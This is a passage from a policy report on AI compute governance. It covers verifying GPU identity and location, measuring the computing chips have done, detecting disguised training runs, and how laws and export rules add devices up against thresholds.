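| One test run | 98.8% | 97.3% to 99.5% | 1.2% |
| Better match of two test runs | 100% | 98.5% to 100% | 0% |

These are good results for a method that needs no new hardware. But 24 GPUs is a very small group, and the confidence interval for the second method allows an error rate of 1.5%, or 15,000 mistakes in one round of checks on a million chips. The task was also easier than a regulator's would be, because every GPU in the test was on the list, so the closest match was usually the right one. A regulator would have to recognise when a GPU wasn't on the list, which means deciding how close a match has to be. Tee and Happel also say that researchers still need to find out whether fingerprints remain stable as a GPU ages, moves and changes temperature.

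Registration could be slow too. A fresh seed every day for five years means 1,826 seeds per GPU. At eight runs per seed, the maker would have to run the program for almost twelve hours on every GPU before selling it. With monthly checks, registration would take about 23 minutes per GPU.

Timing is probably a bigger obstacle. When a server measures distance by delay, every extra millisecond in the round trip adds 100 kilometres to the possible distance. The regulator could subtract the program's normal running time of 2.9 seconds, but would have to know it very precisely. If an owner found a way to run the program just 1% faster, the 29 milliseconds saved could hide a move of up to 2,900 kilometres. Tee and Happel recognise the general problem, and add that the method fails if anyone can simulate a GPU well enough to produce its fingerprint without having the GPU itself. They suggest developing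 several different programs, so that a way around one wouldn't defeat the others.

### Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence

The closest system in use is Fleet Intelligence, which Nvidia introduced in 2025 to help data-centre operators look after their GPUs. According to TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026), it became generally available in May 2026.

The operator installs a small program, called an agent, on its servers. Nvidia says the agent collects only machine data, such as power use, temperature, memory traffic, errors, and how busy each GPU is. It also checks that GPUs have consistent drivers and firmware. The agent can't change a server's settings, and Nvidia has published the agent's source code so that operators can see what it does. The agent sends the data to a cloud service that Nvidia runs, where the operator can view its whole fleet by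 site. Fleet Intelligence therefore covers several fields of a compute passport, but it wasn't designed to record sales or who is renting a GPU.

The service also performs attestation, daily or on demand, much as described above. The GPU measures its firmware and signs the measurements with a key that Nvidia has certified. A separate Nvidia service compares the measurements with the values Nvidia records whenever it builds a new firmware version, and returns a pass or a fail.

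Attestation works only on Nvidia's two newest generations of data-centre GPUs, Blackwell and Vera Rubin. The previous generation, Hopper, which includes the H100 and H200, gets only the monitoring. An operator could therefore enrol X-000417 but couldn't use the service to prove which GPU it was. The chip itself doesn't seem to be the main obstacle. IAPS pointed out in 2024 that the H100 has a protected area for running code that could probably support location checks, and the demonstration that Transformer describes ran on H100s.

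How the service establishes location is less clear. TRT World's *Nvidia developing chip location tech to curb AI processor smuggling* reported before the launch that the service would estimate a GPU's position from delays in its communication with Nvidia's servers. TecnoAndroid reports that Nvidia still hasn't explained exactly how it will verify locations during government audits. Outsiders therefore can't judge how hard it would be to fake a location.

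Nvidia says that Fleet Intelligence covers more than 100,000 GPUs. Even if each were as powerful as three H100s, together they would make up only about 2% of the world stock that Epoch AI estimated.

Reports differ on what Nvidia can learn from its monitoring software. Jacobs wrote in *Nvidia's new monitoring software shows where AI GPUs are running worldwide* that the company could tell if its chips appeared in forbidden regions, although it couldn't disable them. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia* says that Nvidia doesn't automatically receive location data from every customer. Korea JoongAng Daily's *Nvidia tightens chip tracking ahead of Huang's congressional appearance* cites TechCrunch's report that the tool gives Nvidia no data directly and can't identify smuggled stock by itself. The later accounts fit better with how Nvidia now presents the tool,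 as a way for operators to show inspectors what hardware they have and where it is.

Whichever account is right, a smuggler has no reason to install the agent. Nvidia now requires it of some overseas cloud companies, but even those companies could enrol only the GPUs they want inspectors to see. To notice that any were missing, an inspector would need a separate list of every GPU the company had bought.

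## How could the computing a device has done be measured?

The simplest estimate needs no meter. As with a missing chip, rated speed multiplied by time gives an upper limit. For one H100 over 30 days, that is

990 × 10^12 FLOP/s × 2,592,000 s ≈ 2.6 × 10^21 FLOP.

Real jobs fall short of this, mostly because chips spend time waiting for data from memory or from other chips. A chip's utilisation is the share of its rated speed that it achieves. At 40% utilisation, the H100 would do about 1.0 × 10^21 FLOP in the month.

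The chip's specifications don't give its utilisation. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from the think tank RAND, gives a range from below 1% to around 90%, depending on the job, the hardware and the software. The H100 could therefore have done anywhere from less than 2.6 × 10^19 FLOP to about 2.3 × 10^21 FLOP in the month.

Even the upper limit depends on the number format. The H100 can do about 1,980 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers (Petrie and Aarne, 2025, *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*), twice its 16-bit speed, so a developer working with 8-bit numbers could exceed the limit above. A passport should list a rated speed for each format.

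### Billing records

Cloud companies charge by the chip-hour, which is the use of one chip for one hour. Multiplying a customer's chip-hours by the chip's rated speed and an assumed utilisation gives a rough total of the computing done. The customer can't easily falsify this total because the company keeps the records. Companies also meter the data going in and out of a cluster, which helps to show whether chips elsewhere took part in the same job.

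The accuracy of the result depends on the chip speed and utilisation assumed. *Governing Through the Cloud* estimates that a customer would need around 60,000 H100s for 90 days, at 34% utilisation, to perform 10^26 operations. Assuming each chip's speed is 990 trillion operations per second, about 38,000 would be enough. Two honest cloud companies could report very different totals for identical bills unless the regulator set the speed and utilisation to use.

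Billing records usually overstate how much computing was done, since a customer who reserves 1,000 GPUs and leaves them idle still pays for them. A company that uses its own chips may have no bills, but it probably keeps similar records to divide chip time among its teams.

### Counters and electricity meters

The H100's debugging counters track instructions and memory accesses as well as operations, but reading them in detail is often impractical. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) reports that one monitoring method that relied on Nvidia's profiling tool added between 1,200% and 5,300% to a program's running time, so a one-hour job would take at least 13 hours.

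O'Gara and colleagues suggest metering something simpler, such as clock cycles, the regular ticks that pace a chip's work. Cycles would be easy to count, but the total would be more like a measure of chip-hours than of FLOP, because the number of operations per cycle varies.

Falsified readings are a more serious problem than speed. The operator's own software reads the counters, and it could invent readings or replay old ones from a permitted job (Gargiulo and Kulp, 2026, *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*). A chip could sign its readings with its device key, as it does for attestation. The signature would prove which chip sent a reading, but the reading could still be wrong if somebody had tampered with the meter.

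An inspector who doesn't trust the chip could measure its electricity instead. Baker and colleagues give the calculation, which in words is power multiplied by efficiency and added up over time:

operations = ∫ *P*(*t*) · *e*(*t*) d*t*,

where *P* is the power in watts and *e* is the number of operations the chip performs per joule. The power is easy to measure. The efficiency changes with the number format, memory traffic, clock speed, cooling and wear, so the same electricity bill could fit several different totals. An inspector might only be able to conclude that a chip did one amount of computing if it was training a model and another if it was running one.

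Even with a perfect count of operations, a rule has to specify whether repeated work is included. During training, chips often throw away intermediate results to save memory and calculate them again later. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), Aaron Scher and Lisa Thiergart give the example of an operator who declares a run of 10^25 FLOP when the chips did 1.5 × 10^25. The operator may not be lying, since the declared figure leaves out the repeated work. If the rule is unclear, an honest developer could appear to have hidden a third of its computing.

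### Prepaid computing

A chip could instead use up an allowance as it works, as with a prepaid electricity meter. Petrie (2025), in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, proposes placing thousands of small circuits, called security blocks, across each AI chip. Each block controls a small but essential task, such as some of the chip's additions or the routing of data. Its allowance starts at zero when the chip is switched on, rises when the block receives a valid licence, and falls by one with each operation the block permits. At zero, the block stops doing its task and the chip's results become useless.

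Each licence is tied to a random number that the block has just generated, so an owner can't reuse a licence. A block needs fewer than 40,000 transistors. Ten thousand blocks would need about 400 million, or about 0.5% of the 80 billion on an H100.

Petrie designed the blocks to stop unauthorised use, but they could also be used to measure computing, because the licences issued for a chip set an upper limit on the work it has done. This limit would often be too high, because a chip loses its remaining allowance whenever it is switched off, and the regulator would have counted that allowance as used. The blocks also count whatever task they control, so someone would have to convert, say, a million routing decisions into FLOP.

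The newer design, which has not yet been built, would be more secure because an attacker would have to disable most of the blocks on every chip without damaging the circuits around them. *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using A Firmware-Based Design* (Petrie, 2024) describes an earlier version that puts the licence check in firmware. Existing chips such as the H100 might support this within a year, so it would be quicker to introduce, but an attacker might need to defeat only one mechanism per chip.

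### A guarantee processor beside the chip

The most ambitious proposal is the flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or flexHEG. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) describes a second, smaller processor, called the guarantee processor, sealed in a tamper-proof enclosure with the AI chip. Everything entering or leaving the chip passes through the guarantee processor. The design would be public, so that people who don't trust the chip's maker could check it.

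The guarantee processor would issue signed receipts recording how much computing went into a result. If three devices contributed *X*, *Y* and *Z* FLOP to a model, their guarantee processors could combine the receipts into one for *X* + *Y* + *Z*. They could then issue a receipt showing only that the total was below a limit *L*, so the developer wouldn't have to reveal the exact figure.

Adding up the receipts is harder than it looks, because chips working on the same model constantly exchange results. Suppose chip A does 2,000 FLOP and sends its result to chip B, which does another 1,000 and sends the new result back with a total of 3,000. If A simply adds this to its own 2,000, it gets 5,000, although the two chips have done only 3,000 between them. Petrie and Aarne avoid this by keeping a separate entry for every chip:

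1. Each chip is switched off and on again to clear its memory. Its guarantee processor then creates a new session number and sets that session's count to zero.
2. Whenever the chip sends data, the guarantee processor attaches its whole log, with one count for every chip that has contributed so far.
3. The receiving processor adds any chips that are missing from its own log. For chips already there, it keeps the higher of the two counts.

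In the example, A receives a log with 2,000 for A and 1,000 for B. It already has its own 2,000, so it adds only B's entry, and the total is 3,000. A log for a million chips would take about 30 megabytes, which is small compared with the gigabytes that chips send one another during training.

A developer could still cheat by bringing in the results of an earlier run disguised as ordinary training data, which Petrie and Aarne call laundering. Their first remedy is for an auditor to inspect the outside data and confirm its origin. The second is to make the developer wait before using it. If each run could use at most 10^26 FLOP and data had to wait three months, a developer chaining runs together would need well over two years to reach 10^27 FLOP. Small amounts of data could enter without an inspection or a wait, as long as the log recorded them.

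The design also has practical difficulties. The enclosure has to let out up to 1,200 watts of heat from a single chip while keeping tools out, and nobody has published how much sending all of a chip's traffic through a second processor would slow the chip. Ansari notes that the guarantee processor is a single point of failure, unlike the thousands of blocks in the off-switch design. An existing prototype measures power but is far short of the full system.

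FlexHEG devices were originally meant to enforce rules by themselves, without any authority knowing who owned them or where they were. Petrie and colleagues now consider this unrealistic, at least at first. They expect early versions to need occasional physical inspections, and inspectors would need a register of owners and locations. So flexHEG could supply a passport's usage field, but it would still depend on the rest of the passport.

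### Snapshots of a training run

In 2023, Yonadav Shavit proposed checking the job itself instead of counting operations. At random moments, the hardware would copy the contents of a chip's memory and securely store a hash of the copy, a short code like the one that identifies firmware in attestation. In a later audit, the developer would have to produce full copies that match the stored hashes, along with the code and data that explain how the memory changed from one copy to the next. The auditor could re-run part of the training to see whether it produces the same result.

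Once auditors know what the job was, they can calculate how much computing it needed. Training a standard language model takes about six operations per parameter (one of the adjustable numbers that make up the model) for each token (piece of text) it processes. A model with 50 billion parameters trained on 9.5 trillion tokens therefore needs about 2.85 × 10^24 operations (FLOP). This is the lower of the two figures that Scher and Thiergart distinguish, because it leaves out repeated work.

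The main drawback is that the auditor sees the model and the code, which are a developer's most valuable secrets. As Ansari explains, Shavit considered mathematical proofs that would keep both secret, but found them too inefficient at this scale. He suggested that both sides agree on a neutral group of computers for the checks, and left a secure and efficient procedure to future research. Audits would also take a lot of skilled engineers' time.

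### Making the hours add up

A developer could pass an audit of one training run while carrying out another in secret. Compute accounting is meant to prevent this. The operator declares every job, and the auditor checks that the jobs account for nearly all the computing the site's chips could have done.

Take an invented site with 10,000 H100s. Over 30 days it has 7.2 million GPU-hours to account for.

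| Use | GPU-hours | How an auditor could check it |
|---|---|---|
| Training the 50-billion-parameter model above | 2,000,000 | Re-run parts of the job |
| Answering customers' questions | 4,300,000 | Reproduce a sample of answers |
| Weather simulations | 400,000 | Inspect the code and results |
| Switched off or under repair | 200,000 | Compare with electricity readings |
| Unexplained | 300,000 | |
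| **Total** | **7,200,000** | |

At full speed, the chips could have done about 1.1 × 10^24 FLOP in the unexplained hours, roughly a ninth of the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP. If the other entries are correct, the operator has shown that no secret run of 10^25 FLOP took place at the site that month, and the auditor doesn't need to find out what happened in the unexplained hours.

The unexplained hours could matter over a longer period. Ten months with the same gap would leave enough time for a run just above the threshold, so the auditor would have to carry them forward from month to month. Larger sites are also harder to check. About 4% of the hours at the example site are unexplained. At New Carlisle, which has the equivalent of 700,000 H100s, 4% of a month's capacity is about 7.2 × 10^25 FLOP. To rule out a secret run of 10^25 FLOP there, the operator would have to account for all but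 about 0.6% of the site's capacity. This is probably too strict to be workable, since Meta's training speed for Llama 3 varied by 1% to 2% with the time of day alone, according to Baker and colleagues. Ruling out a run of 10^26 FLOP would be more realistic, because a 4% gap would be too small for such a run.

The calculation also depends on how efficiently the declared jobs ran. The training job in the table takes 2 million GPU-hours at 40% utilisation, but 1.6 million at 50%. An operator who achieved 50% could declare 40% and use the extra 400,000 GPU-hours for undeclared work. But if the auditor assumes 50% to be safe, an honest operator who only managed 40% can't account for 400,000 GPU-hours. Baker and colleagues suggest assuming the best utilisation that similar sites have achieved and helping operators to reach it, perhaps with compensation.

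Compute accounting covers only the chips on the auditor's list, so an operator could evade it by using a hidden data centre. It also works only if operators can't disguise one kind of job as another.

### Telling training from other work

Some methods try to recognise a job without looking at its code or data. *Governing Through the Cloud* reported in 2024 that classifiers had reached 95% accuracy at distinguishing AI jobs across ten types of model. The classifiers learned from MIT researchers' records of more than 3,000 jobs run on one of the university's computing systems.

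*Governing Through the Cloud* itself gives reasons for caution. In this line of research, the experimenters mostly ran the labelled jobs themselves, on few kinds of hardware, so the data were tidier than a real cloud company's would be. An error rate of 5% may also be too high. If a company ran 10,000 innocent jobs and ten reportable ones, it would flag about 500 innocent jobs along with nine or ten of the reportable ones. Nobody in those tests was trying to fool the classifier, and Ansari wrote in April 2026 that nobody had yet systematically tested deliberate evasion.

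Two studies have since done so. Rahman and Tajdari took nine readings once a second, including power, temperature and memory use, all of which Nvidia GPUs can report without slowing down. They recorded 1,404 runs, 421 of which were disguised training. Over five rounds, they devised new disguises and retrained the classifier to detect them. Some disguises throttled the GPU or imitated cryptocurrency mining, and others hid short bursts of training among ordinary requests to a model.

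Gargiulo and Kulp clamped a probe around the power cables of a single H200 instead of relying on the GPU's own readings. They sampled the current 10 million times a second, for five seconds per recording. Their classifier had to distinguish between training, running a model, and work unrelated to AI. They then tested it on four ways of disguising the work.

| | Rahman and Tajdari | Gargiulo and Kulp |
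|---|---|---|
| Source of readings | The GPU's own sensors | A probe on the power cables |
| Hardware | Nine GPU models, up to eight GPUs together | One H200 |
| Overall accuracy | 98.2% | 97%, without disguises |
| Detection of most new disguises | 95.2% on average | At least 99% for three of the four |
| Detection of the hardest new disguises | 43% to 87% | 48% to 88% |

In both studies, the disguise that was hardest to detect mixed ordinary requests with LoRA, a light form of training that adjusts a small add-on and leaves the rest of the model unchanged. This is less worrying for a regulator looking for large training runs, because developers use LoRA to modify existing models, not to build the largest ones.

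Training is hard to hide for physical reasons. A model in training has to work backwards through its calculations as well as forwards, and the backward pass takes about twice as much computing, so training needs about three times as much energy as running the model on the same amount of text. Each training step also ends with an update to the model, which appeared on the H200 as a short, deep dip in power. When Gargiulo and Kulp added a rule to look for this dip, they caught at least 98% of the disguised LoRA runs. However, they devised the rule after seeing which disguise worked best, and it has not been tested against an opponent who knows about it.

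Disguises also slow training. The four on the H200 cut its speed by 28% to 69% compared with ordinary training of the whole model, so 10,000 GPUs using one of them would do the work of 3,100 to 7,200.

These results make classification much more credible than it was in 2024, but the tests used at most eight GPUs, while large training runs use thousands. Rahman and Tajdari's classifier caught more than 99% of disguised runs on several GPUs at once, which suggests that larger runs may be easier to spot. It also mistook other work for training in about 3% of the half-minute stretches it examined. If these mistakes were spread evenly, every GPU doing other work would trigger three or four false alarms an hour, so a regulator would have to look for patterns across many GPUs and many hours.

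The first method needs no extra equipment, but it fails if the operator can forge the GPU's readings. The second avoids that problem, but somebody has to install probes in the operator's data centre and make sure that nobody moves them.

### Capacity or use?

A regulator could start recording devices' capacity now, using model numbers. The operator can't lower the figure by changing software, and the figure stays the same from year to year. It also reveals nothing about what the owner is working on. If capacity is used to estimate how much computing took place, any error is an overestimate, which is safer for a regulator worried about missing something.

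Use is worth recording because the law mostly applies to use. The EU's threshold applies to the computing that went into a particular model, which can't be determined from a device's capacity. A record of use also lets a company show that it did not carry out a large run. But a single running total for each chip wouldn't be enough, because dozens of customers may use one GPU over its lifetime. The record has to break the total down by customer, and preferably by job.

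In the invented example, a German developer rented GPU X-000417 and 1,023 others for the second half of 2025. At full speed, the 1,024 GPUs could have performed about 1.6 × 10^25 operations, which is above the EU's threshold. At the assumed 35% utilisation, they performed about 5.6 × 10^24, which is below it. A regulator with only the capacity figure would have reason to question the developer, but would need a record of use to find out whether the GPUs had passed the threshold.

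A passport should therefore record capacity for every chip. For large customers, cloud companies could add chip-hours, which they already count. A field for operations performed is worth reserving, but regulators shouldn't rely on it until chips have meters that their operators can't falsify.

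## How would devices be added together, and what total would trigger oversight?

A regulator that has a capacity figure for every chip still needs an aggregation rule to determine which chips count together. The rule sets who or what each total is calculated for, the unit, the period, and the trigger, which is the total at which oversight begins. Each choice can change whether oversight applies, even when nobody disputes the records.

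### One set of chips, many totals

Take an invented AI developer called Alder, whose chips are all H100s:

- It owns 600 in Oslo. It rents 200 of these to a hospital and uses the other 400 itself.
- Its subsidiary, Birch, owns 500 in Madrid.
- It rents 400 from a cloud company in Stockholm, whose data centre holds 10,000. A fast link connects these to Alder's own 400 in Oslo, so all 800 can work on one job.

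The trigger in the US export rule of November 2026 is equivalent to 758 H100s. The table compares Alder with that number only and does not cover the rest of the rule.

| What the regulator adds up | H100s | Reaches 758? |
|---|---|---|
| Chips that Alder owns in its own name | 600 | No |
| Chips at the Oslo site | 600 | No |
| Chips connected for one job | 800 | Yes |
| Chips that Alder and Birch own | 1,100 | Yes |
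| Chips that Alder and Birch can use | 1,300 | Yes |
| Chips at the Stockholm site | 10,000 | Yes |

Counting by owner is easiest because it needs only sale records and a company register, but it misses any chips Alder rents. Counting by site suits inspectors, who can check a building against a list, but it makes the Stockholm operator answerable for 10,000 chips that may be doing hundreds of unrelated jobs. Counting by connected cluster comes closest to the computing power one training run could use, although a technician can change the total by reconfiguring the network.

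The 1,300 chips that Alder and Birch can use is probably the most useful figure for a regulator looking for companies that could build a very capable model. Calculating it also takes the most paperwork, because the regulator has to see the rental contracts as well.

The 400 rented chips count towards two totals, the cloud company's as owner and Alder's as user. This is fine for checking each company against a limit. But a regulator who added Alder's 1,300 to the cloud company's 10,000 would get 11,300, when only 11,100 chips exist. National totals should count every chip under the same kind of holder, such as its owner.

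The unit matters because chips differ in speed. Suppose Birch replaces its 500 H100s with 250 of Nvidia's newer B200s. Its chip count halves, but its computing capacity rises by about 14%. US export rules account for this difference by adding up the chips' total processing performance (TPP), which is about 15,800 for an H100 and 36,000 for a B200, according to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026).

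A total of computing done also has to be counted over a defined period. At 40% utilisation, Alder's 800 connected chips would take about a year to perform 10^25 FLOP. If Alder trained one model on them from 1 July 2025 to 31 July 2026, the run would use about 1.08 × 10^25 FLOP, with 5.0 × 10^24 in 2025 and 5.8 × 10^24 in 2026. The run would exceed a limit of 10^25 FLOP per training run, but would stay under the same limit applied to each calendar year.

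### Adding up the training of one model

Laws on AI models mostly avoid the question of whose chips to count by adding up the computation used to train each model. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has "high impact capabilities" once the total computation used to train it passes 10^25 FLOP, according to the official text in the European Commission's *Article 51*. Eduverse's *General-purpose AI models* reproduces the consolidated text of July 2026, which has the same threshold. BCLP's *Racing towards the August 2025 EU AI Act compliance deadline* describes guidelines that use a lower figure, 10^23 FLOP, to help decide whether a model counts as general-purpose.

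California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, sets its limit at 10^26 operations. Orrick's *California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) explains that the total includes fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other material changes after the original training. If a developer trained a model with 8 × 10^25 operations and later refined it with another 3 × 10^25, the total of 1.1 × 10^26 would pass the limit.

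Most of SB 53's duties also depend on revenue, applying only to developers that, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year. Latham & Watkins' *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI* notes that the law covers anyone who has trained a frontier model or started to, so a developer can't put off its duties until training is finished.

An earlier California bill, SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, handled two of these choices differently. According to the California State Assembly's analysis, the bill covered a model only if training it took more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million at market prices. As computing gets cheaper, $100 million buys more of it, so the cost test would have let the effective limit rise automatically. The bill also set a separate limit of 3 × 10^25 operations for fine-tuning a covered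 model. This would have helped when one company modified another's model, because the second company could have checked its own fine-tuning against that limit.

Developers can calculate a model's total training compute either from the hardware they used or from the size of the model and its training data. An EU research volume, *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models*, examines both methods and finds a need for standard methods.

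### The triggers so far

The table lists these laws alongside a revoked US order, the new export rule and a proposed treaty. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) propose the treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants governments to halt development of AI far more capable than people.

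| Source of the trigger | What it sums over | Total | What follows | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | One model's training | 10^25 FLOP | Risk assessment, mitigation, incident reports | Law |
| California SB 53 | One model's training, with later changes | 10^26 operations | Published safety information; more duties for large developers | Law |
| US Executive Order 14110 | One model's training | 10^26 operations | Report to the government | Revoked January 2025 |
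| US Executive Order 14110 | One connected cluster | 10^20 operations per second | Report to the government | Revoked January 2025 |
| US remote-access rule | Capacity supplied to companies from listed countries, across linked data centres | 12,000,000 TPP (758 H100s) | Export licence | In force since 19 November 2026 |
| Scher and colleagues | One cluster | 16 H100-equivalents | Registration and monitoring | Proposal |
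| Scher and colleagues | One training run | 10^22 FLOP | Approval in advance | Proposal |
| Scher and colleagues | Further training of an existing model | 10^23 FLOP | Ban | Proposal |
| Scher and colleagues | One training run | 10^24 FLOP | Ban | Proposal |

The executive order's cluster test also required a minimum network speed, which Ansari gives as 100 gigabits per second, though accounts of the order differ. Reaching 10^20 operations per second takes about 101,000 H100s at their 16-bit speed. At full speed, those chips could perform 10^26 operations, the order's other limit, in under 12 days. At 8-bit speed, half as many chips would be enough. For training runs, Scher and colleagues deal with this ambiguity over precision by counting the operations performed or their 16-bit equivalent, whichever is higher.

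The thresholds also differ because they serve different purposes. The EU and California want information about the models trained with the most computing, while Scher and colleagues want to stop such training. Their ban would start at a tenth of the EU's threshold. They set this limit slightly below the amount used for models near the state of the art in August 2025, to leave a margin in case better methods produce more capable models from the same amount of computing.

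Fixed limits become outdated. As chips improve, more developers pass any given limit, which is a reason to raise it. But better training methods produce a more capable model from the same amount of computing, which is a reason to lower it. Ansari cites a recommendation to raise the EU's figure to 10^26 and review it regularly. The European Commission can change that figure through a faster procedure than passing a new law. Under the proposed treaty, the head of its technical body could change a limit immediately if delay posed a security risk, but after 30 days the change would need the approval of both the United States and China.

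### What 16 H100s could do

The treaty's lowest capacity trigger, 16 H100-equivalents, is far below anything in current law. Governments would have to place every cluster above that size in a declared facility and open it to monitoring. Chips would belong to the same cluster if they are in one place, exchange data at more than 25 gigabits per second, or share work over a network. Two eight-GPU H100 servers in one building would therefore be exactly at the limit, and a third would exceed it.

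A cluster also has to be declared if it has more than 1,280 gigabytes of memory, the amount in 16 H100s, even if it calculates more slowly than they do. Ten H200s would exceed this threshold because each has 141 gigabytes, although they calculate no faster than ten H100s.

Scher and colleagues assume that developers train with 8-bit numbers at 50% utilisation, which they call realistic but optimistic. On that assumption, 16 H100s could perform in a year

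16 × 1,980 × 10^12 FLOP/s × 0.5 × 31.5 million s ≈ 5 × 10^23 FLOP.

That is half the threshold for the proposed ban, 1/20 of the EU's threshold and 1/200 of California's. The owner could pass the treaty's threshold for advance approval in about a week, but would need two years to reach the threshold for the ban.

The same sum can run backwards. If *L* is the largest training run a regulator is willing to miss, *T* is the longest time a developer would spend on one, and *s* is the useful speed of each chip, then the capacity to watch for is

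*C* = *L* / (*s* × *T*).

With *L* at 10^24 FLOP, *T* at two years and *s* at 990 trillion operations per second (half of the H100's 8-bit speed), *C* comes to 16. A regulator enforcing only the EU's threshold could set the registration trigger at 160, and one enforcing only California's could set it at 1,600. A very low trigger is therefore necessary only if the limit on training is also very low.

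Scher and colleagues chose 16 H100s as a compromise, partly because few individuals own that many, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, and partly because clusters of fewer than 100 chips may be quite hard to find. As chips get faster, fewer of them will be needed to reach the threshold. By the TPP ratings above, eight B200s, which fit in one server, would already exceed it.

An owner could try to get round a capacity limit by spreading chips across several buildings. Eight sites with 16 H100s each could together perform 10^24 FLOP in three months, if the slow links between them didn't delay the work. The treaty would count the sites as one cluster if they shared the job. But no single site would appear on its register, so finding them would depend on sales data, informants and other intelligence. The draft treaty would not register every chip. A compute passport would help because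 the regulator could see that one owner had 128 chips before knowing whether they were connected.

Once a cluster is registered, its government would have to update the entry at least every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving chips. Broken chips would count as working until inspectors certified their destruction, so owners couldn't remove chips from the count by falsely reporting them as scrapped.

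### Export rules that count quantities

Export officials have more practice at adding up chips than AI regulators do. The most elaborate attempt was the AI diffusion rule, which the Biden administration published in January 2025. It used several sums at once:

- A buyer in most countries could receive up to 26,900,000 TPP per calendar year without a licence, according to Mondaq's *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence "Diffusion" Rulemaking* (2025). That is about 1,700 H100s.
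- Most countries had an overall allocation of 790 million TPP, or about 50,000 H100s. Mondaq's *US Department Of Commerce Issues Interim Final Rule* (2025) reports that a government could double it by giving security commitments.
- Certain approved companies could keep no more than 25% of their AI computing power outside the United States and its close allies. A copy of the conditions on CustomsMobile shows that the total included chips owned by every parent and subsidiary, so a company couldn't improve its share by moving chips to a sister firm.

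The first two limits had gaps. The buyer's allowance reset each January, so one company could have received 1,699 H100s in December and another 1,699 a few weeks later. Small purchases also didn't count towards the country's allocation, according to Tom's Hardware's *US Commerce Department confirms harsh new AI export rules*. Thirty unconnected buyers could therefore have imported more between them than the entire allocation without using any of it.

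The rule did require notices that would have revealed some of this. Buyers had to tell BIS, the US export-control office, when they reached the yearly limit, according to JD Supra, and exporters had to give advance notice of shipments of 3,200,000 TPP or more, about 200 H100s. The rule never took practical effect. BIS announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule, and rescinded it on 19 November 2026.

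Under a draft US export rule from early 2026, officials would have tried to stop anyone from combining small batches of chips, rather than adding the batches together themselves. An installation of fewer than 1,000 chips could avoid a licence if the exporter monitored the chips and the buyer used software that stopped them from joining a larger cluster, according to The Indian Express' *US mulls new rules for AI chip exports*. This could work well if the software were hard to remove. Larger installations would have required assurances between governments and visits by US officials. The highest threshold was 200,000 chips run by one company in one country, according to Tom's Hardware's *US gov't preps sweeping export controls for Nvidia, AMD AI hardware*.

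The Commerce Department withdrew the draft in March 2026, and an official told Reuters that it had never got beyond an early stage, according to Tom's Hardware's *US gov't revokes controversial AI hardware export rule*. The draft's unit was Nvidia's GB300, a much faster chip than the H100. A thousand GB300s have a TPP of about 54 million, more than four times the limit that the department adopted eight months later.

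### The November 2026 rule

The remote-access rule is the only one of these export rules now in force. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) is an interim final rule, so it took effect before the public had commented on it. Comments are open until 19 January 2027. Data centres that already supplied listed companies above the limit have until 17 February, 90 days from 19 November, to get a licence.

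Its limit of 12,000,000 TPP is less than half of what the diffusion rule allowed each buyer per year. Someone running 758 H100s at 40% utilisation would need almost 13 months to reach the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP.

The rule adds up computing power across linked data centres, which Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) defines as facilities networked to share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole. The link can be digital, so distance doesn't matter. The rule applies to the customer's ultimate parent, not just the company that signs the contract. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) explains that it also covers a customer from an unlisted country that trains models for a company from a listed one.

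The official summary doesn't make clear whether the limit applies to each customer separately or to several customers combined. It refers in one place to computing supplied to "companies" and in another to "an entity". A data centre serving two unrelated Chinese customers with 400 H100s each would pass the limit only if the two amounts were added together.

A customer could also try using data centres that have no link to each other. If a Chinese company rents 700 H100s at each of two sites, neither total passes the threshold of 758. But an older control may still apply. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) reports that BIS now interprets it as requiring a licence when a listed company uses more than half of a data centre's computing power. The company's 700 H100s would be over half of a site with 1,000, but if each site had 2,000, the rentals would fall below both thresholds.

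BIS makes sellers do much of the counting. If a data centre won't show a chip exporter the checks it runs on its own customers, the exporter is presumed to know that the chips will serve a listed company. This is a clever way to get information that officials don't have, because the data centre can't buy more chips until it shares those checks. A data centre that later passes the limit with chips it already has also needs a licence.

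The rule requires a licence to export any quantity to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, with an exclusion for American companies. Exporters using the exclusion must file monthly reports giving the parties and their ultimate parents, the destination, the product, its TPP and the quantity, according to National Law Review. A regulator could use these reports to add up a company's purchases, but not to trace individual chips, because the required details don't include serial numbers.

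The rule may not last in its present form. BIS previously advised that providing computing capacity fell outside its export regulations, and it supported a bill to extend its powers, according to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026). A data centre could use that history to argue that BIS has exceeded its authority. Writing the rule into law would settle the matter, and Nvidia supports doing so, according to Hindustan Times' *Nvidia tightens export controls ahead of CEO Jensen Huang's Congress grilling*. The company has also promised to apply the rule worldwide.

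### How banks handle splitting

Banks have dealt with the same problem since the 1970s. US law requires a bank to report cash transactions above $10,000. Several cash deposits by or for the same person on one business day count as one, even at different branches, if the bank knows about them. Someone who deposits $6,000 in the morning and $5,000 in the afternoon would trigger a report.

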